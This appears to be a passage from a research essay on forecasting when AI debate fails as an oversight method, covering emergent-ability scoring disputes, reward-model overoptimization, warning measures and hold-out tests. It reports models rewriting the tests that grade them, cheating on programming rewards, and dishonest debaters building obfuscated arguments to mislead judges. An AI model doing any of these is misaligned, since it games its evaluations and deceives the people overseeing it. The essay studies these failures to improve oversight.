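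A failure can also seem to go away before it returns. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models learned to program in a setting where they could try to rewrite the tests that graded them. They tried this without success for about 10 training steps, then tried to solve the problems legitimately. At about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, using a different strategy that worked. Both models followed this pattern in all five runs. A researcher who stopped at step 20 would have concluded that the models no longer tried to rewrite the tests.

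### Jumps that came from the scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the reported jumps came from the researchers' choice of score. An addition problem usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p⁵. Steady improvement in p from 50% to 70% to 90% then looks like a sudden jump in the score, which rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

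More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the LaMDA models by the probability they gave to the right option, the sudden jumps in performance disappeared. They also generated more arithmetic problems and found that small GPT-3 models that had seemed to score zero actually scored slightly above chance.

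Smooth curves also appeared in a setting close to debate training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a language model optimizes against an imperfect substitute for human judgment. A large reward model played the part of the human, and smaller reward models trained on its preferences supplied the reward. The true score, from the large model, first rose and then fell. When the researchers optimized by picking the best of n drafts, the true score followed the curve

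R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the optimization has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it with up to 60,000. This was an advance prediction, but a shorter extrapolation than the increase in drafts suggests, because d grows very slowly with the number of drafts. It rose only about 30%, from about 2.4 at 1,000 drafts to 3.2 at 60,000. They used a slightly different formula for reinforcement learning, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fitted methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

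Gao and colleagues found a threshold in the amount of training data. Reward models of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, and all of them improved beyond that point. More importantly, the language models in the study were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. The researchers warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could do this, and advised caution in extrapolating them. Obfuscated arguments seem closer to deliberate manipulation than to the gradual decline the curves describe.

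### What research since 2025 has concluded

Research in 2025 and 2026 found that both sides of this dispute were partly right. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as models got better at predicting text. On the others, performance got worse, reversed direction, jumped, varied too much to follow or showed no trend.

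The same task sometimes behaved differently in different studies. Lourie and colleagues found a clean trend on a test of common sense in one study and a reversal in another, although the studies shared some training text. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, one study showed no trend because its models were too similar in ability, but a trend appeared with a wider range of models. The flat results for reasoning tasks in the 2024 debate studies could have the same cause.

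Changing the score removes some jumps but not all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey since updated with work from 2026, describes several experiments in which jumps persisted under continuous scores. It also criticizes the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used for arithmetic, which counts how many pieces of the answer are wrong. If a model answers 2,724 instead of 9,724, this score counts one error, even though the answer is off by 7,000.

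Berti and colleagues also describe contrary evidence. A statistical analysis of thousands of models on public leaderboards found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks, though the curves often rose and fell. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) sums up the dispute similarly, saying that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity in scaling but don't eliminate it.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits much of this evidence. They trained many copies of the same model, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data. Near the size at which an ability seems to emerge, the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that hadn't. The chance that a copy learned the task rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size may see a sudden jump because one model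 happens to fail and the next larger one happens to succeed.

Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset part of it 80 times and retrained it each time on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they hadn't learned the answer format. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all of them had learned the format. The split at 10% remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous score. On an addition task, there was still a real threshold. No copy succeeded below a minimum model size, at which the two groups abruptly appeared. That size was well below the size at which most copies succeeded.

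If debaters learn to build obfuscated arguments like this, a single training run could easily fail to produce one that does. Suppose a fifth of the runs at some capability level produce a debater that builds such arguments. Researchers who did three runs would see no such debater about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and they would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The dispute also provides a standard for judging a claimed break in debate error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes in the score, the subset of questions and the prompt, and if researchers can identify a change in how the model works. For debate, this would mean checking that the extra errors came from flaws the honest debater couldn't locate, rather than from an unusually hard batch of questions.

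### Measures that might change first

A judge's verdict is either right or wrong, so debate error is an all-or-nothing score of the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized. A smoother measure might reveal a gradual change before any verdict flips, but only if it tracks the honest debater's ability to find the flaw.

The earlier example, in which an honest debater has 50 checks to find one flaw, shows the difference if the debater checks the steps in random order.

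| Steps in the argument | Average checks needed to find the flaw | Chance that 50 checks find it | Debate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 10.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 40 | 20.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 60 | 30.5 | 83% | 17% |
| 100 | 50.5 | 50% | 50% |

The error rate is zero in the first three rows, but the number of checks doubles each time the argument doubles in length. A researcher could work out from those rows alone that 50 checks will no longer be enough once the argument has more than 50 steps. Recording only whether the debater found the flaw would give no warning, because the debater always finds it in arguments of up to 50 steps.

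Researchers could measure how well the honest debater finds flaws by planting a known mistake in an argument, making the argument longer or more difficult, and recording how often and how quickly the debater locates the mistake. They would need to know where the mistake is but not the answer to the debated question, so this could work even on questions that nobody can grade. However, people can only plant mistakes they recognize, so planted mistakes are probably easier to find than the flaw in an obfuscated argument, and the warning could come too late. The nearest existing measurement is the critic's lead over the judge in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but that concerns whether the critic can tell that a solution is wrong, which it may be able to do without locating the mistake.

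**The correct side's rating advantage** has no upper limit, so it can keep changing when the error rate is close to zero. But it adds little information beyond the error rate. When a debater faces its own copy, an advantage of 382 points is equivalent to an error rate of 10%, and 220 points to 22%. The advantage would fall only at the threshold. Pooling results from many opponents would make the ratings less noisy and so might reveal a slow decline sooner. The growth of this advantage in the 2024 studies is weak evidence about long arguments that no quotation can settle.

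A judge's confidence may fall before it starts choosing wrongly. If its probability for the right answer drops from 95% to 80%, 65% and 52% as questions get harder, the error rate stays at zero, but the decline is obvious. In the invented case with a true error rate of 22%, a judge that could recognize its own guesses would report about 50% confidence on 30% of the questions. Researchers could notice this even if they couldn't grade any verdicts.

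But judges don't always know when they are guessing. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael reported that people's confidence matched their accuracy better in debates than in consultancies, but those debates were about stories with verified quotations. He also said that the AI judge in the study by Khan and colleagues had believed an unopposed consultant about 90% of the time. Because sound and obfuscated arguments look so alike, a judge who trusts both will be confidently wrong about the obfuscated ones. A judge who distrusts both will lose confidence in long honest arguments, which would produce false alarms.

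Pan and colleagues proposed detecting sudden changes in behavior directly, because the ones in their own experiments came with so little warning. Their detectors compare a new agent with a trusted one of moderate ability and flag behavior that differs too much. A detector for debate could compare a debater's speeches with those of an earlier version of the same debater and flag, for example, a sudden increase in the number of sub-claims that neither side disputes. It would flag the change only after the debater had changed, but possibly before training had made the new tactic common.

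No debate experiment so far seems to have tested any of these measures as a warning of obfuscated arguments.

### Hiding the hardest cases

Researchers can test an extrapolation by hiding the results for the hardest questions or the widest capability gap and predicting them from the rest. When both difficulty and the gap vary, they have to choose carefully which results to hide. To choose the settings of its curve, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* excludes from the fit any point that exceeds a hidden point on every axis at once. If a debate researcher hid the results for medium difficulty and a medium gap, this rule would also exclude all debates with both harder questions and a wider gap. Including them would test interpolation instead of extrapolation.

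This test can detect a threshold that lies between the fitted cases and the hidden ones, but not one that lies beyond them all. In the invented case, a trend fitted at gaps of 100 and 200 could predict the error at 300 correctly and still be 12 percentage points too low at the gap we care about. A failed prediction is more informative, but researchers would still have to find out why it failed, because the hardest band may have a less reliable answer key or more questions that the debaters can't answer either.

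Comparing several curves has a similar weakness. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tried lines that start flat and then bend. Such a line could in principle describe a feasibility threshold, but only with measurements on both sides of the bend.

More flexible formulas don't solve this problem. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* compares its formula with three simpler versions that can in principle match the same curves. The full formula predicted held-out results better on most tasks because it included more correct assumptions about how networks behave. We don't have comparable knowledge of how obfuscated arguments arise.

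A researcher could allow for a break by adding a part to each curve that takes effect only beyond the data, and trying every position for it there. If the smooth part of the curve predicts 10% error and the judge guesses on obfuscated questions, the forecasts would range from 10% error if no questions are obfuscated to 50% if all of them are. No amount of data from below the threshold would narrow this range.

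Hold-out tests are common in research on how models improve with scale, but the debate studies from 2024 to 2026 don't seem to have used them. Several of these studies have enough data for a rough version. With the 169 pairings in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, for instance, a researcher could remove the weakest judges and try to predict their error from the rest.

### Bringing the threshold within the tested range

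Researchers could also handicap the honest debater so that the threshold moves down to questions with known answers. In the example above, debaters with 5, 10 and 20 checks begin to lose when arguments have more than 5, 10 and 20 steps respectively. From these results, researchers could predict that a debater with 50 checks will begin to lose at more than 50 steps. This is still an extrapolation, but it is based on thresholds they have observed.

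The best evidence that this approach can work comes from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which studied models that learn to cheat on programming tasks. It defined the onset of cheating as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts cheat. A simple simulator, fitted to 10 training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion parameters with a typical error of 11%, across eight training setups that weren't used in the fitting. The median onset from five training runs of the larger model was a less accurate predictor, with an error of about 24%.

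The simulator could do this because cheating had already occurred in the smaller model's runs, on tasks from the same set. It could not have predicted a kind of cheating that never appeared in those runs. Deng and colleagues also found that how often a model cheated at the start didn't determine when cheating would take over, and that the onset varied between repeated runs of the same setup. For debate, a low rate of obfuscated arguments early in training would therefore offer little reassurance, and a forecast should give a range of likely thresholds instead of a single value.

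A handicap may also produce the wrong kind of failure. An honest debater allowed few checks runs out of time, whereas a weaker model may read the faulty step and not recognize the mistake. A stronger model could recognize the mistake but still run out of time. If researchers tried both handicaps and got similar forecasts, we would have more reason to trust the forecasts.

Obfuscation also requires a dishonest debater that can build obfuscated arguments, so handicapping the honest side is not enough if the dishonest debater can't yet do this. Researchers could train it on examples, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows how few might be needed. Only two of the eight models it tested learned to exploit a flawed reward on their own. The experimenters then trained the other models on about 15,600 sample solutions, of which only 1.2% contained the exploit, and this greatly increased cheating in later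 training. Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated, even though other models of about its size did. The threshold may therefore depend on model family as well as capability, and a test with one family could miss what another would learn.

Researchers may also be able to bring out an ability before a model would normally show it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) did this by altering a small number of attention heads, the parts of a language model that connect one word to another. To do the same for obfuscation, researchers would first have to know which heads matter for it, and nobody currently does.

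Debate researchers have tried only parts of this approach. Kenton and colleagues handicapped both the judge and the critic in their 2026 training experiments, but not to look for obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano observed obfuscated arguments in physics debates between people, but didn't vary the difficulty of the questions or the time available to the honest debater. It would be reasonable to start by repeating those debates with AI debaters, using increasingly long arguments and several time limits.
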